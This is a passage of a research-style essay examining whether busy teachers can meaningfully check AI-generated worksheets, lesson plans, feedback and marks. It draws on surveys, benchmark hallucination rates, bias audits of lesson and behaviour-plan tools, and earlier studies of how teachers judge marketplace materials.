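# Can time-pressed professionals meaningfully oversee the AI-generated content they adopt? Evidence from schools

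## What does it mean for a teacher to oversee AI-generated material?

Many teachers now use artificial intelligence to draft lesson plans, worksheets, quizzes, comments on student work and, less often, marks. They usually use a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini, though publishers have also added AI features to the curriculum products that schools already buy. Oversight here means that a teacher reviews what the software produces and decides whether students should get it. Schools and vendors rely heavily on this step. EdReports' *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026) reviewed the public product and marketing material of ten companies that supply American schools and found that human oversight was a recurring theme. It found much less evidence about the AI features themselves. EdReports, an independent reviewer of school curricula, holds that with such tools "the teacher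 should remain the final check on what reaches students".

In an invented but ordinary case, a physics graduate who teaches general science to thirteen-year-olds asks a chatbot for a worksheet on the circulation of the blood, with twelve questions and an answer key. It is nine in the evening and the lesson is the next morning. The worksheet arrives in under a minute and looks right, and she has perhaps five minutes to decide whether to use it. Question 7 asks whether the statement "arteries carry oxygenated blood" is true or false, and the key gives "true". That is correct for most arteries, but the pulmonary artery, which the class textbook covers, carries deoxygenated blood from the heart to the lungs. A student who has read the textbook and answers "false" will lose the mark.

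The teacher in this example is a human in the loop, which means she must review or approve the AI system's output before it takes effect. The term describes only that requirement, so it applies whether she works through all twelve questions or prints the sheet unread. Checking is narrower and means comparing the output with a source, a standard or her own knowledge before she uses it.

Checking can go wrong in several ways that are easy to confuse. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. For example, the teacher half remembers the pulmonary artery, sees "true" in the key and decides that she must have misremembered. Complacency is checking a system less than its error rate warrants, usually because it has seemed reliable. Her last ten worksheets were fine, so she does not open the key and never forms a judgement that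 could conflict with it. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse, over months or years, after a machine takes over the task. The worry here is that a teacher who no longer writes questions will get worse at spotting faults in them. Lack of time is a separate problem, since even a teacher with none of these failings cannot work through twelve questions in one minute.

### The conditions of meaningful oversight, and a test

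Oversight is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, skill, time and authority to find and fix faults, and does so often enough to change what reaches the people affected. The worksheet comes without sources, so the teacher has to check it against a textbook, syllabus, rubric or answer key that is independent of the AI. She could settle question 7 quickly this way, but she would need the skill to recognize that question 7 is the one to look up, and a physics degree is of limited help with that. She has five minutes for twelve questions and twelve answers, or about twelve seconds for each.

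Authority looks like the easiest condition to meet, at least for a worksheet, because nobody stops a teacher from rewriting it or throwing it away. In a Gallup survey of 2,069 American public school teachers from February and March 2026, only 18 percent had received any formal guidance from administrators on how to use AI, and 34 percent had received no guidance at all on any of ten tasks (Malek Ash and Senseman, 2026, *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*). Most teachers who do get guidance on a task say that it neither encourages nor discourages the use of AI. So the decision is theirs, but that leaves open how much checking would be enough.

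A reviewer can meet all four conditions and still change nothing, which is why the definition includes a result. It yields a test for any arrangement: does the reviewed output reach students in better shape than the unreviewed output would have? Suppose that drafts carry *f* faults each on average, where a fault is anything that makes the material wrong or unsuitable for the class. The reviewer removes a share *c* of them, and her own edits introduce *e* new ones. Students then meet *f*(1 − *c*) + *e* faults where they would have met *f*, and the review passes the test only if *cf* is greater than *e*. With two faults per worksheet, a teacher who catches one fault in four and adds one slip of her own in every four worksheets brings the average down from 2 to 1.75. She passes. A colleague who spends twice as long on fonts and phrasing and catches no fault does not, however many edits she makes.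 (The count treats all faults as equal, and a fuller version would give serious ones more weight.)

Passing the test is therefore a modest achievement. Anyone who relies on the reviewer to make the tool safe, such as a vendor or legislator, needs *c* to be high, not just above zero. The test also doesn't compare the chatbot's worksheet with the one the teacher would have written unaided, and the AI draft might well be better even without review.

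Measuring *c* is harder than defining it. Software logs can show the unchanged acceptance rate, the share of AI drafts that a reviewer passes on without edits, but this rate is ambiguous because a good draft needs no edits. A planted-error experiment is more direct. Researchers insert known mistakes into material and record how many reviewers correct them.

### Four kinds of content

The check depends on what the AI has produced. For lesson plans and resources, such as the worksheet, the teacher compares one document with the syllabus and with what she knows of the class. She reads it once for all thirty students, so a fault she misses reaches all of them. She can still correct it aloud when the class gets to question 7. But accuracy is only part of the check. EdReports points out that a generated passage may be well made and still not fit the standards, pacing or design of the course around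 it, and a teacher can see that only by looking at the course as well as the passage.

Feedback has to be accurate about a particular piece of work. To check an AI-generated comment that an essay "needs more evidence in the second paragraph", the teacher must read that paragraph, and then do the same for twenty-nine other essays. This reading is much of the work of giving feedback, so a proper check uses up much of the time that the AI draft saved.

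To check an AI-generated mark, a teacher needs the rubric and the student's answer side by side, because the mark alone gives her almost nothing to inspect. She also needs to know that the tool treated similar answers alike, which she cannot learn from a single script. Errors in marking can matter more than errors in a worksheet, because a mark may count towards a grade, whereas a worksheet error usually causes some confusion and has to be corrected.

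Students see some AI output directly, such as a tutor's explanation, a hint, or a problem whose difficulty the software adjusts as they work. EdReports notes that tools of this kind remove the human checkpoint between the AI and the student. No teacher reads the output first, so there is no human in the loop in the sense above. A district can still try out a product before buying it, or a teacher can read a sample of the exchanges afterwards. The district's trial is a form of central review, in which a specialist or team checks material once for many teachers. Some products use the same data for the teacher's view and the student's experience, which makes it even harder to say where the review should happen.

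Teachers have little guidance on the kinds of AI-generated content that are hardest to check. Malek Ash and Senseman found that 58 percent of teachers had no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback, and 69 percent had none on using it for one-to-one instruction or tutoring.

### How many teachers use AI, and for what

In the United States, most of the growth in teachers' use of AI came within about a year. Kaufman, Woo and colleagues surveyed 9,126 English, mathematics and science teachers for the research organisation RAND in spring 2024 (*Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals*). A quarter had used AI for planning or teaching in the 2023–24 school year, under a broad definition that included adaptive learning software and voice assistants as well as chatbots. Use was higher among secondary teachers (34 percent) than elementary teachers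 (18 percent), and lower in poorer schools than in the most affluent ones. By spring 2025, RAND's figure for the same three subjects had reached 53 percent, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025). EdWeek Research Center surveys show a similar jump, from 34 percent in 2023 and 32 percent in 2024 to 61 percent in 2025, according to Langreo's *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here’s Why* (2026).

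Since then, AI use among American teachers has stopped rising. Langreo (2026) reports in *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* that educators' use held steady over the year to November 2026. Brenan (2026) puts Gallup's figure for the last school year at 59 percent in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*. In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), 62 percent of the 545 teachers surveyed had used AI for their work by early May.

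Teachers' use of AI varies widely between countries. In TALIS 2024, the international teacher survey behind the OECD's *Teaching for today’s world*, about three quarters of teachers in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had used AI in their work. The average across OECD member systems was 36 percent, and the figure for France was 14 percent, though these numbers are now two years old. *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests* (Kenney) describes a June 2026 YouGov poll of 1,033 teachers in the United Kingdom, commissioned by the education technology show Bett. Eight in ten used AI for their work, and four in ten used it every week, double the weekly share of a year before. *From novelty to normal* (Wespieser, 2026) reports that a majority of teachers in England were already using AI weekly by autumn 2025, based on data from Teacher Tapp, an app that surveys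 more than 10,000 teachers a day. The two polls drew on different panels, which may explain why their weekly figures differ.

The share of teachers who have used AI overstates how many use it regularly. When Ipsos asked American teachers how many days a week they use AI for planning, preparation or administration, 44 percent answered none, 22 percent one day and 8 percent all five. Wespieser found that only 14 percent of teachers in England had used AI to plan their most recent lesson, and 1 percent had used it for the whole plan.

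Among teachers who do use AI, the Ipsos, YouGov and Teacher Tapp surveys give these shares for the main tasks:

| Task | United States, spring 2026 | United Kingdom, June 2026 | England, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning lessons | 52% | 76% (planning and worksheets together) | 54% |
| Making quizzes or other materials | 69% | included above | 50% (quizzes only) |
| Writing to parents | 41% (includes reports) | 39% | 41% |
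| Marking or grading | 15% (includes written feedback) | 8% | 46% |

The English figure for marking, 46 percent, is out of line with the others. Wespieser adds that this use is more limited in depth and concludes that most use is outside live teaching and marking, so the figure probably includes many teachers who have tried AI on only a small part of the job. American Institutes for Research's *Teaching With AI* (2026), which covers a single American district, also places grading, feedback and the analysis of student work among the less common uses. So most of the AI material that teachers review is material they can read once for a whole class.

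Direct use by students is harder to measure. The teachers in the Ipsos poll estimated that their students use AI in the classroom 1.3 days a week on average, the same as the average for teachers' own use in preparation. More than half said zero days, and 14 percent said every day of the week. Not all of what students read this way will be teaching material, but no teacher will have read it first.

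All of this comes on top of a long working week. RAND found that American teachers reported working 49 hours a week in 2025, four fewer than in 2024 but ten more than their contracts required. Steiner, Levine and Doan (2026), in *Teacher Well-Being, Pay, and Intentions to Leave in 2026*, found that 30 percent of American teachers also work outside their school system, for an average of 13 hours a week. Stomp's *Three-quarters of Singapore teachers use AI, more than double overseas peers* gives the TALIS figures as 47.3 hours in Singapore and 41 across the OECD. In the same survey, according to Education International's *Using Artificial Intelligence*, 52 percent of teachers named too much administrative work as a significant source of stress, while 31 percent named too many lessons.

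### Two expectations

Teachers are trained to judge teaching material, which is a reason to expect their checks to work. Across the OECD, 57 percent of teachers hold a master's degree or its equivalent, and teachers average about 17 years of experience, according to the OECD's survey. They know which students will struggle with which questions, and they have handled worksheets thousands of times. They also do not seem especially credulous about AI. Only 16 percent of the AI users Ipsos polled thought that AI had improved their materials a lot, and 28 percent thought it had not improved them at all. Among English teachers who avoid AI, 56 percent cite doubts about its reliability. However, scepticism does not by itself show that a teacher will catch a specific error in a worksheet.

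The opposite expectation is that people who adopt a tool to save time will have little time to check its output, since each minute of checking reduces the saving. In Wespieser's data, 35 percent of the teachers who do not use AI believe that it will not save time because its outputs need checking. If that belief keeps careful teachers away, those who do adopt AI will tend to be people who check less or who find checking quick, and the surveys cannot distinguish between the two. The time that AI saves also may not go into review. Of the British users in Kenney's report, 51 percent said that AI eased their workload but only 35 percent worked fewer hours, and most felt that other demands had taken up the hours they saved.

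The two expectations are compatible as long as checking takes much less time than writing. If a worksheet takes forty minutes to write by hand, two to generate and ten to check properly, the teacher saves twenty-eight minutes even after checking it. Using AI for feedback and marks saves far less time, because checking them repeats so much of the work. The science teacher working at nine in the evening also saves little, but for a different reason: she was never going to spend forty minutes on a worksheet. Without the chatbot she would have used last year's sheet or a page of the textbook, which other people had already checked.

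## What can be wrong with AI-generated teaching material?

Last year's worksheet has been through at least one classroom, where students tend to find the mistakes. When a chatbot produces a new worksheet, the teacher is the first person to read it. How hard its faults are to find depends on what she needs besides the worksheet itself. She can spot a false statement if she knows the subject, but to spot a wrong answer in a maths key she has to do the problem. Omissions are easy to miss because nothing on the page points to them. She can detect poor fit with the syllabus only by comparing the worksheet with the rest of the course. Some biases are even harder to find because they consist of differences between documents.

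### False statements

Suppose a handout on the American suffrage movement says the Eighteenth Amendment gave women the vote. It was the Nineteenth; the Eighteenth introduced Prohibition. Most history teachers would notice the error at once, but a science teacher covering the lesson might not.

Chatbots make such mistakes partly because they often give an answer when they do not know one. A benchmark from a firm that tests AI models, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, measures how often this happens. It covers factual recall in fields that include the humanities, science, health and law. Its "hallucination rate" looks only at the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and gives the share of them on which the model produced a wrong answer when it could have declined:

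hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Current models differ widely on this measure. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 4 percent and its Gemini 4 Carbon 11 percent. OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, scored 59 and 55 percent at their highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Astra's rate was high even though only one other model answered more of the questions correctly. The rate can also change sharply between versions. In September, on an earlier edition of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

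If two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, the one with a rate of 59 percent gives about 24 wrong answers to the other 40. The one with a rate of 4 percent gives one or two wrong answers and mostly responds "I don't know" to the rest. A teacher using the first model gets about 84 confident answers, and their wording may not show which 24 or so are wrong.

These figures come from hard questions and can't be read as error rates for worksheets. Artificial Analysis dropped the questions that had become too easy for the models, and even the best model on its autumn leaderboard answered only 68 percent correctly. Any of these models should do far better on questions about the circulation of the blood. But because scores vary between models, a teacher who has had good results with one chatbot can infer little about another, or about the same product after its vendor has changed the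 model behind it.

### Errors that show only when someone works the problem

A maths worksheet includes this question: "A jacket costs £60 after a 20 percent discount. What was the original price?" The answer key gives £72, which is £60 plus 20 percent. The correct answer is £75, because the discount applied to the original price and £60 is 80 percent of it. £72 is plausible enough that a teacher who reads the key without doing the sum will probably miss the error, and a student who gets £75 will think that she has misunderstood percentages.

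A teacher can work through a question and still miss a fault in it. Suppose a question asks for the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 7 and 13 centimetres, and the answer key gives 25 centimetres. The sum is correct, but no such triangle exists because the two shorter sides together are shorter than the third. The teacher will find this fault only if she tries to draw the triangle or remembers the rule.

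*Connecting Feedback to Choice* (Sarkar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists mathematical errors among educators' complaints about AI lesson plans but does not report how often they occur. The leading models can now do mathematics far beyond school level, so errors like the one in the jacket question should be rarer than they were, but finding the remaining ones still takes as long as doing the worksheet.

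### Omissions

In 2024 ChatGPT produced a lesson plan for a Massachusetts civics standard called "Civil Rights and Equal Protection for Race, Gender, and Disability". The plan did not mention the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, any activist for women's or disability rights, or any of the landmark Supreme Court cases on equal rights. A teacher could confirm that every sentence in such a plan is true and still not notice what it leaves out, because to notice that she has to know already what the lesson should contain.

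The example comes from Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025), in *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, who set out to see what a busy teacher would get. They first asked ten local history teachers how they would ask a chatbot for a lesson plan. Most wrote a single broad request, and only two said that they would follow it up with a request for changes. The researchers therefore used two short prompts, "Write a lesson plan for" followed by the name of the standard, and the same request for a "highly interactive" lesson. In August 2024 they gave both to ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for each of the state's 53 eighth-grade civics standards. The result was 310 plans containing 2,230 activities. (Gemini declined to write about some standards, including those on elections and political protest.)

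They then coded each activity by Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level scale of thinking that teachers have used since the 1950s. Where an activity offered several options, they coded the most demanding one.

| Level | Activities | Example from the plans |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | 1,010 | A quick discussion of what students already know about elections |
| Understand | 462 | A short written reflection on checks and balances |
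| Apply | 545 | A mock protest in which the teacher assigns the roles |
| Analyze | 85 | A study of how political cartoons portray civic and private life |
| Evaluate | 31 | A judgement, from primary sources, of how far Native Americans influenced the US government |
| Create | 98 | A public service career profile that students write themselves |

Ninety percent of the activities fell in the bottom three levels. The researchers counted only 213 that reached the top three, so at least 97 of the 310 plans had none. A reader in a hurry could easily miss this, because many activities told students to "analyze" something when they would really be explaining or applying what the teacher had just told them. The researchers had to ignore the plan's verb to code these activities. The demanding tasks also tended to be in the optional part of the lesson. In Gemini's plans, 55 of 65 extension activities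 reached the top three levels, compared with 58 of 615 activities for class time. Asking for a "highly interactive" lesson helped little. It cut the share of pure recall in Gemini's plans from 61 to 43 percent, but it did not increase the share of activities in which students create something.

Trust and colleagues rated the diversity of content on a four-level scale by the education scholar James Banks. At the lowest level, a lesson mentions a few notable people or holidays from under-represented groups. At the second, called additive, it includes more of their history but leaves the main story unchanged. At the third, students see events as those groups experienced them, and at the fourth, students take action on a civic problem. About 94 percent of the activities had no multicultural content that the researchers could code. Nearly all the rest were additive. One activity reached the third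 level and none reached the fourth.

The plans are more than two years old, and teachers now use chatbots that are several generations newer, so the shares do not describe what a teacher would get today. Recall is not a fault in itself, because every lesson has to introduce its subject, and the researchers counted a teacher's presentation as "remember". Banks's scale reflects one view of what civics is for, and not every teacher or school board agrees with it. The study also did not compare the plans with human-written ones, although earlier research had found similar gaps in the lessons that teachers sell one another online.

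*Bots and Beginners* (Kessner and Kaka, 2025) compared three AI lesson plans with three by trainee teachers in their final semester. Ten experienced social studies teacher educators rated the plans without knowing who or what had written them. The AI plans scored higher for clarity, the match between objectives and assessment, and the inclusion of inquiry. Many of the raters said they would rather teach from them. But the raters often found the inquiry in the AI plans formulaic, and the trainees' plans, though uneven, sometimes went deeper into the history. Six plans is a very small sample, and trainees set a low standard for comparison. In Sarkar and colleagues' blind comparisons, 16 experienced maths educators preferred the work of professional curriculum designers to that of a customised GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, by 58.7 to 41.3 percent.

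The two comparisons cover different subjects, so they support only a rough ranking, which places AI plans of that period between a trainee's and a professional's. The raters in *Bots and Beginners* praised the AI plans for clear structure and tidy alignment. This matters for checking because a quick reader notices these qualities first, and a plan can have both and still leave out the Americans with Disabilities Act.

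### Poor fit with the course

A worksheet can be accurate and complete but wrong for the class using it. Suppose question 9 on the circulation worksheet asks why the left side of the heart has a thicker wall than the right. The expected answer is that the left side has to pump blood around the whole body, at higher pressure, but this class does not study pressure until the spring. Half the students will leave the question blank, and the teacher will have to improvise a lesson on pressure or leave the question unexplained.

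A teacher who has taught the course for years may find this the easiest fault to spot, but the physics graduate may not know what the class covered last year. *AI Teacher Assistants*, a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families and schools, warns that these tools can break up the planned sequence of a course and that new teachers may lack the experience to judge the output. It advises teachers to give the tool their existing curriculum before asking it for anything, which at least makes a good fit possible.

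The damage can build up over a term. A stray question wastes a few minutes, but lessons generated separately may never return to an idea that the course was meant to develop. A teacher who checks each lesson the night before she teaches it will find this hard to notice.

### Biases that appear only across many outputs

By default, lesson-plan generators tend to produce teacher-led lessons. For *Pedagogical Biases in AI-Powered Educational Tools*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues collected 90 plans from plain GPT-4 and two popular school products, MagicSchool and SchoolAI. They chose six eighth-grade topics, two each in maths, science and history, and generated five plans per topic with each tool. The plans mostly kept the teacher in control, and students seldom set goals or took the initiative. The most common kind of classroom talk was rote repetition of key facts. Extended dialogue, in which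 students build on one another's ideas, was largely absent.

Lessons that all follow the same pattern because nobody chose otherwise are a problem, even if each would be acceptable on its own. Many teachers favour explicit instruction and would not count a teacher-led lesson as a fault, and even those who prefer discussion would accept one. Trust and colleagues found a small instance of this repetition: in 15 different plans, Gemini suggested that students create and analyse their own hypothetical scenario, which is a decent idea in any one plan.

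Chen and colleagues also built a generator that included a definition of student agency in its instructions to GPT-4. Its plans scored significantly higher for agency. Some of that gain was guaranteed, because the researchers scored the plans against the same ideas they had put into the instructions. Still, it shows that low agency is a default that a better request can change. A teacher who uses the same tool every week can also notice the pattern, because she sees all the plans.

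A teacher checking one student's plan has no chance to spot a bias that depends on who the student is. Common Sense Media tested Gemini and MagicSchool by asking for plans to manage a student's behaviour. The prompts differed only in the students' names, which were typically male or female and "white-coded" or "Black-coded" (Education Week, 2025). The sample was 50 white and 50 Black students, according to the California School Boards Association's *Research highlights areas of concern with AI teacher assistants*. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) reports that the tools recommended more punitive measures for students with Black-coded names and more supportive ones for students with white-coded names. Each plan looked innocuous on its own, and the researchers saw the difference only when they compared large numbers of them, according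 to EdSurge's *More Schools Are Considering Education-Focused AI Tools* (2025).

More time would not have helped a teacher detect this bias. Suppose that, for the same description of a disruptive student, a tool recommends sending the student out of the room in 40 percent of plans when the name is Black-coded and 25 percent when it is white-coded. Suppose also that a fair tool recommends removal in 40 percent of plans for everybody, and that both tools produce the same plans with the same frequency for a student called Lakisha. If a teacher asks for a plan for Lakisha and it recommends removal, either tool was equally likely to write it, so she cannot tell from the plan whether her tool is biased, however long she studies it. She would need to compare it with what the tool would have written for an otherwise identical student called Emily, which nobody asked for.

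She may still decide that removal is too harsh and change it. That would help Lakisha, but it works only when the plan is bad on its own. A slightly stern plan within the normal range will pass. Comparing the plans she has requested for several real students does not solve the problem either, because the students behaved differently, so their plans should differ.

She could also run the request again under another name, but chatbots give varying answers even to identical requests, so she would learn little from one pair of plans. An auditor would need about 150 plans for each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap between 40 and 25 percent at the usual level of statistical significance. With 50 for each, the chance is a little over one in three. Privacy International's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* reports that the vendors said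 they could not reproduce the findings of the Common Sense Media audit. Random variation is one reason to be careful with that response, because a few reruns could easily miss a real difference. However, an audit of a hundred students is also too small to measure a modest difference precisely.

A larger experiment on written feedback shows the same kind of bias in more detail. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four language models comment several times on each of 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders. The essay stayed the same, but the prompt sometimes added a sentence about the student, for example that she was Black, had a learning disability or was an English language learner. Words typical of the feedback for English learners, such as "spelling", "vocabulary" and "tense", made up about 5 percent of the words counted when the prompt did not describe the student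 and nearly 9 percent when it called her an English learner. Words such as "argument", "evidence" and "reasoning" became less common. Students labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female or unmotivated got more praise and less criticism than their counterparts.

The label's influence was obvious in a few comments, such as one about how community service can benefit "girls like us", but not in most. Correcting the spelling of "technology" is good feedback if the student misspelled it, and the teacher can't know that the AI would have commented on the argument if the same essay had no label. Tan and colleagues needed about 300 essays per condition before the word patterns stabilized.

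The size of the effect depends heavily on what the teacher tells the tool. When Tan and colleagues supplied only a name, the shifts were smaller and less consistent than with an explicit label. The newest models they tested, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are now old. Leaving out the student's background should remove much of the problem, but the essay itself can contain clues to it. In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025), swapping gendered words in student essays, such as "he" for "she", changed the feedback by a small to medium amount. Marks can shift too. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a research review, describes an experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave identical writing different scores depending on the race, social class and type of school in the student's profile.

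AI tutors raise the same problem, and no teacher reads their output before students see it. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) tests these tutors with a simulated student and varies only the cues to the student's background. Combining cues to gender and ethnicity often produced larger gaps than either cue alone. Simulation avoids exposing real children to biased lessons, but simulated students make different mistakes from real ones and ask for help differently, so the gaps in a classroom could be larger or smaller.

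## How did teachers judge adopted materials before AI?

Teachers chose and adapted unvetted material long before chatbots could write it. They got it from colleagues, web searches and online marketplaces such as Teachers Pay Teachers, where teachers sell one another lesson plans and worksheets. How they handled that material is a good guide to how they handle AI drafts. But it is hard to say how well they judged it, because experts and teachers disagree about what makes material good.

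### Two curricula and five supplements

In spring 2024, American teachers of English, maths and science used two core curricula and five supplements at least once a week on average, according to *Teachers' Use of Instructional Materials from 2019–2024*, a RAND report by Doan, Woo and colleagues (2025). A core curriculum covers a full course, and a supplement covers only part of one. These counts don't measure how heavily teachers rely on each source. Some of these teachers already used AI, but teachers were also combining materials in 2018–19, when they averaged 1.7 core curricula and 3.8 supplements.

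About 20 percent of teachers used a single curriculum with few or no changes. Another 10 percent used one but changed it heavily, 25 percent relied mainly on material they had written themselves, and 45 percent combined several sources. About 90 percent of those with a commercial curriculum modified its lessons, most often by adding something. When Educators for Excellence (2025), an American teachers' organisation, asked why teachers supplement, the most common answers were that the curriculum was not engaging and that it was hard to adapt for students at different levels.

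Doan, RAND's lead author, does not think mixing materials is necessarily a problem, but he told Schwartz (2025), in *Why Most Teachers Mix and Match Curricula*, that it makes it harder for a school system to keep its teaching coherent from one grade to the next. Most teachers were already deciding for themselves what to use and what to change, so for them a chatbot's worksheet is one more supplement among several.

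### What experts made of the most popular lessons

The most detailed review of such material is *The Supplemental Curriculum Bazaar* (Polikoff and Dean, 2019), a study for the Fordham Institute, an American education think tank. It covers 328 of the most downloaded high-school English lessons and units from three websites. Anyone with an account can sell on Teachers Pay Teachers. Share My Lesson, which belongs to a teachers' union, is free and takes uploads from anyone. ReadWriteThink is also free, but its two parent associations have every lesson peer reviewed before publishing it.

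Five reviewers with backgrounds in English teaching, curriculum and testing scored the materials, with two reviewers for each item. The rubric had 28 ratings, most of them on a scale from 0 to 3, covering alignment with academic standards, the quality of the texts and tasks, the level of thinking required, assessment, usability and cultural diversity. When two reviewers' scores differed by at least two points, the researchers encouraged them to discuss the score but did not require them to agree. Each item also got an overall rating: 0 for very poor, 1 for mediocre and probably not worth using, 2 for good and 3 for exceptional. The mean overall rating was 1.28, and 64 percent of the items scored 0 or 1.

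| | Teachers Pay Teachers | ReadWriteThink | Share My Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items reviewed | 124 | 100 | 104 |
| Teachers using the site weekly, 2017 | 55% | 30% | 2% |
| Items rated very poor or mediocre | 72% | 55% | 63% |
| Mean overall rating (0–3) | 1.18 | 1.41 | 1.29 |
| Mean rating for engagement (0–3) | 1.63 | 2.02 | 1.83 |
| Mean rating for freedom from errors (0–3) | 2.79 | 2.92 | 2.53 |

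Reviewers liked the choice of texts but disliked what students had to do with them. Half of the writing tasks scored 0 or 1, and nearly half of the main activities involved no strategic thinking or reasoning. The assessments for one weeks-long unit on *The Great Gatsby* consisted mostly of recall questions, such as where Gatsby's reunion with Daisy takes place. And 86 percent of the items offered no help with adapting the lesson for students who were struggling, advanced, disabled or still learning English. Factual mistakes had little to do with the low scores. Reviewers found moderate or major errors in only 2 percent of the items, and most of the errors they found were typos. So the most popular human-written lessons were mostly accurate but undemanding, rather like the AI civics plans of 2024.

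Popularity was a poor guide to quality. Among free items on Teachers Pay Teachers, downloads had a moderate correlation of 0.38 with reviewers' overall ratings. On Share My Lesson, the number of comments had a weak negative correlation of −0.21 with reviewers' overall ratings, perhaps because people comment more on material that needs fixing. The other correlations with downloads, comments or user ratings were weaker. User ratings on Teachers Pay Teachers could hardly have helped teachers choose, because they averaged 3.98 out of 4.

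These correlations are limited because Polikoff and Dean looked only at items near the top of the download lists, so they could not compare what teachers chose with what they passed over. Teachers Pay Teachers reports having more than three million resources. If most of the others are worse than the ones studied, teachers chose fairly well from a poor selection.

### What teachers look for

Teachers' own criteria differ from the rubric's. *Teachers' Perceptions of What Makes Instructional Materials Engaging, Appropriately Challenging, and Usable* (Wang, Prado Tuma and colleagues, 2021) combined a national survey of middle and high school teachers with interviews, and found that teachers pay attention mainly to the three qualities in the title. In RAND's *Choosing Classroom Materials Is Complicated* (2021), three of the researchers explain what teachers meant. Engaging materials include games,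 quizzes and links to students' interests, such as a maths problem about baseball. Appropriately challenging materials get harder in steps and are accessible to weaker students. Usable materials open without technical trouble and are easy to edit. The teachers generally saw their role as curating, modifying or creating materials rather than implementing a curriculum.

Accuracy is not on this list. Teachers may take it for granted, and they mostly could with lessons like those in the Fordham sample.

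New teachers seem to apply similar criteria quickly. For *Tensions and Opportunities*, Mertens and Adams (2025) asked six elementary teachers in their first three years to share their screens and think aloud while searching Teachers Pay Teachers as they normally would, until they found something they would use. This was in autumn 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared. The teachers looked for editable files, fonts that young children could read and, very often, free materials. One said that she gives up after twenty minutes and makes her own. Another had watched her mentor download a lesson ten minutes before teaching it. A third was sure that no teacher would "make something that is not of use to their students". Several reserved marketplace material for decorations, extra practice and small-group activities, where a weak resource does less damage. Six teachers can't represent the profession,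 but their searches illustrate how teachers make quick judgements.

Experience seems to change these priorities only slightly. Garay Abad and Hattie (2025), in *The evolving definition of quality*, surveyed 2,102 users of eduki, an online marketplace, in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Teachers with two to five years' experience cared more about stimulating content and compliance with the curriculum. More experienced teachers cared more about ease of use, support for different learning needs and current research. Even on the 13 items that differed most, the average gap was about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The respondents were volunteers, and Garay Abad works for the company that runs the marketplace. The company has since used the results to build a quality rubric with seven dimensions, which include time-efficiency but not factual accuracy. It deliberately left out compliance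 with the curriculum, on the grounds that teachers and schools have to judge that for themselves.

### Do teachers judge badly?

The Fordham study found that teachers download, and sometimes pay for, lessons that experts would not use. But the reviewers scored what was on the website, which may be quite different from what students got, because teachers rarely teach these lessons as they find them. Polikoff and Dean interviewed seven educators, and all the teachers among them described making changes. One adds a short lesson on tone when a worksheet asks about the tone of a chapter. Another advises colleagues to do the assignment themselves first "to make sure it's not broken".

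These accounts come from a handful of people describing their own practice, though, and changing a lesson does not always improve it. Doan and colleagues compared teachers who revise their curriculum by how many of their students have individual education plans, which American schools write for students with disabilities. Among those with mostly such students, 38 percent revised mainly to make the material less challenging, compared with 12 percent of those with few. The easier material may have been what the students needed, or it may have held them back.

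Teachers may also have wanted qualities that the rubric did not credit. The reviewers marked down texts written for younger readers, such as a Roald Dahl book, but one interviewee deliberately searches middle-school material for her weaker students. Most items got no credit for adapting to different students, but the interviewees did not expect one item to do this because they look for a separate resource for each group. One interviewee said, "Two dollars is a lot cheaper than two days of my time," but the rubric had no rating for the time a teacher saves.

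Different goals can't explain everything. The reviewers scored engagement, which is one of the things teachers say they want most, and the most heavily used of the three sites scored lowest on it. Either the reviewers or the teachers may have misjudged what interests teenagers. Teachers can also choose a goal because they misjudge their students' abilities. About three in ten teachers find their curriculum too challenging for their students, according to a RAND survey reported by Education Week (2023), and NCTQ, an American group that campaigns on teacher quality, suspects that many of them underestimate what those students can do. Teachers with a sound goal can still choose unsuitable materials. An expert quoted by Education Week (2025) agrees that some students need extra support to reach grade-level work, but says that it should concentrate on the most important missing skills, and that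 many free online resources offer general review.

Researchers could directly separate poor judgement from different goals by asking teachers to score lessons on the experts' rubric and then choose some for their own classes. If the teachers' scores matched the experts' and they still chose low-scoring lessons, they would be knowingly accepting the weaknesses for some other benefit. If their scores differed, they would probably be missing the weaknesses, or at least judging them by another standard.

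A second test could judge a teacher's choice against her own goal. Suppose she wants practice in summarising for four students who read well below their grade. Researchers could give her two worksheets that are identical except for a fault in one that defeats this purpose, such as a passage that is much too hard. If she picks the faulty one, she has failed by her own standard, so researchers would not have to defend a rubric. Researchers could also score lessons before and after teachers edit them, or assign teacher-chosen and expert-chosen supplements to classes at random and measure what students learn. Neither the Fordham study nor RAND's surveys did any of this.

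Without those tests, I think the evidence supports only a narrower claim. Teachers paid close attention to whether material suited their class, but there is little sign that they routinely checked it for errors. Only 2 percent of popular lessons had serious errors, so teachers had little reason to check.

### What changes when a chatbot writes the material

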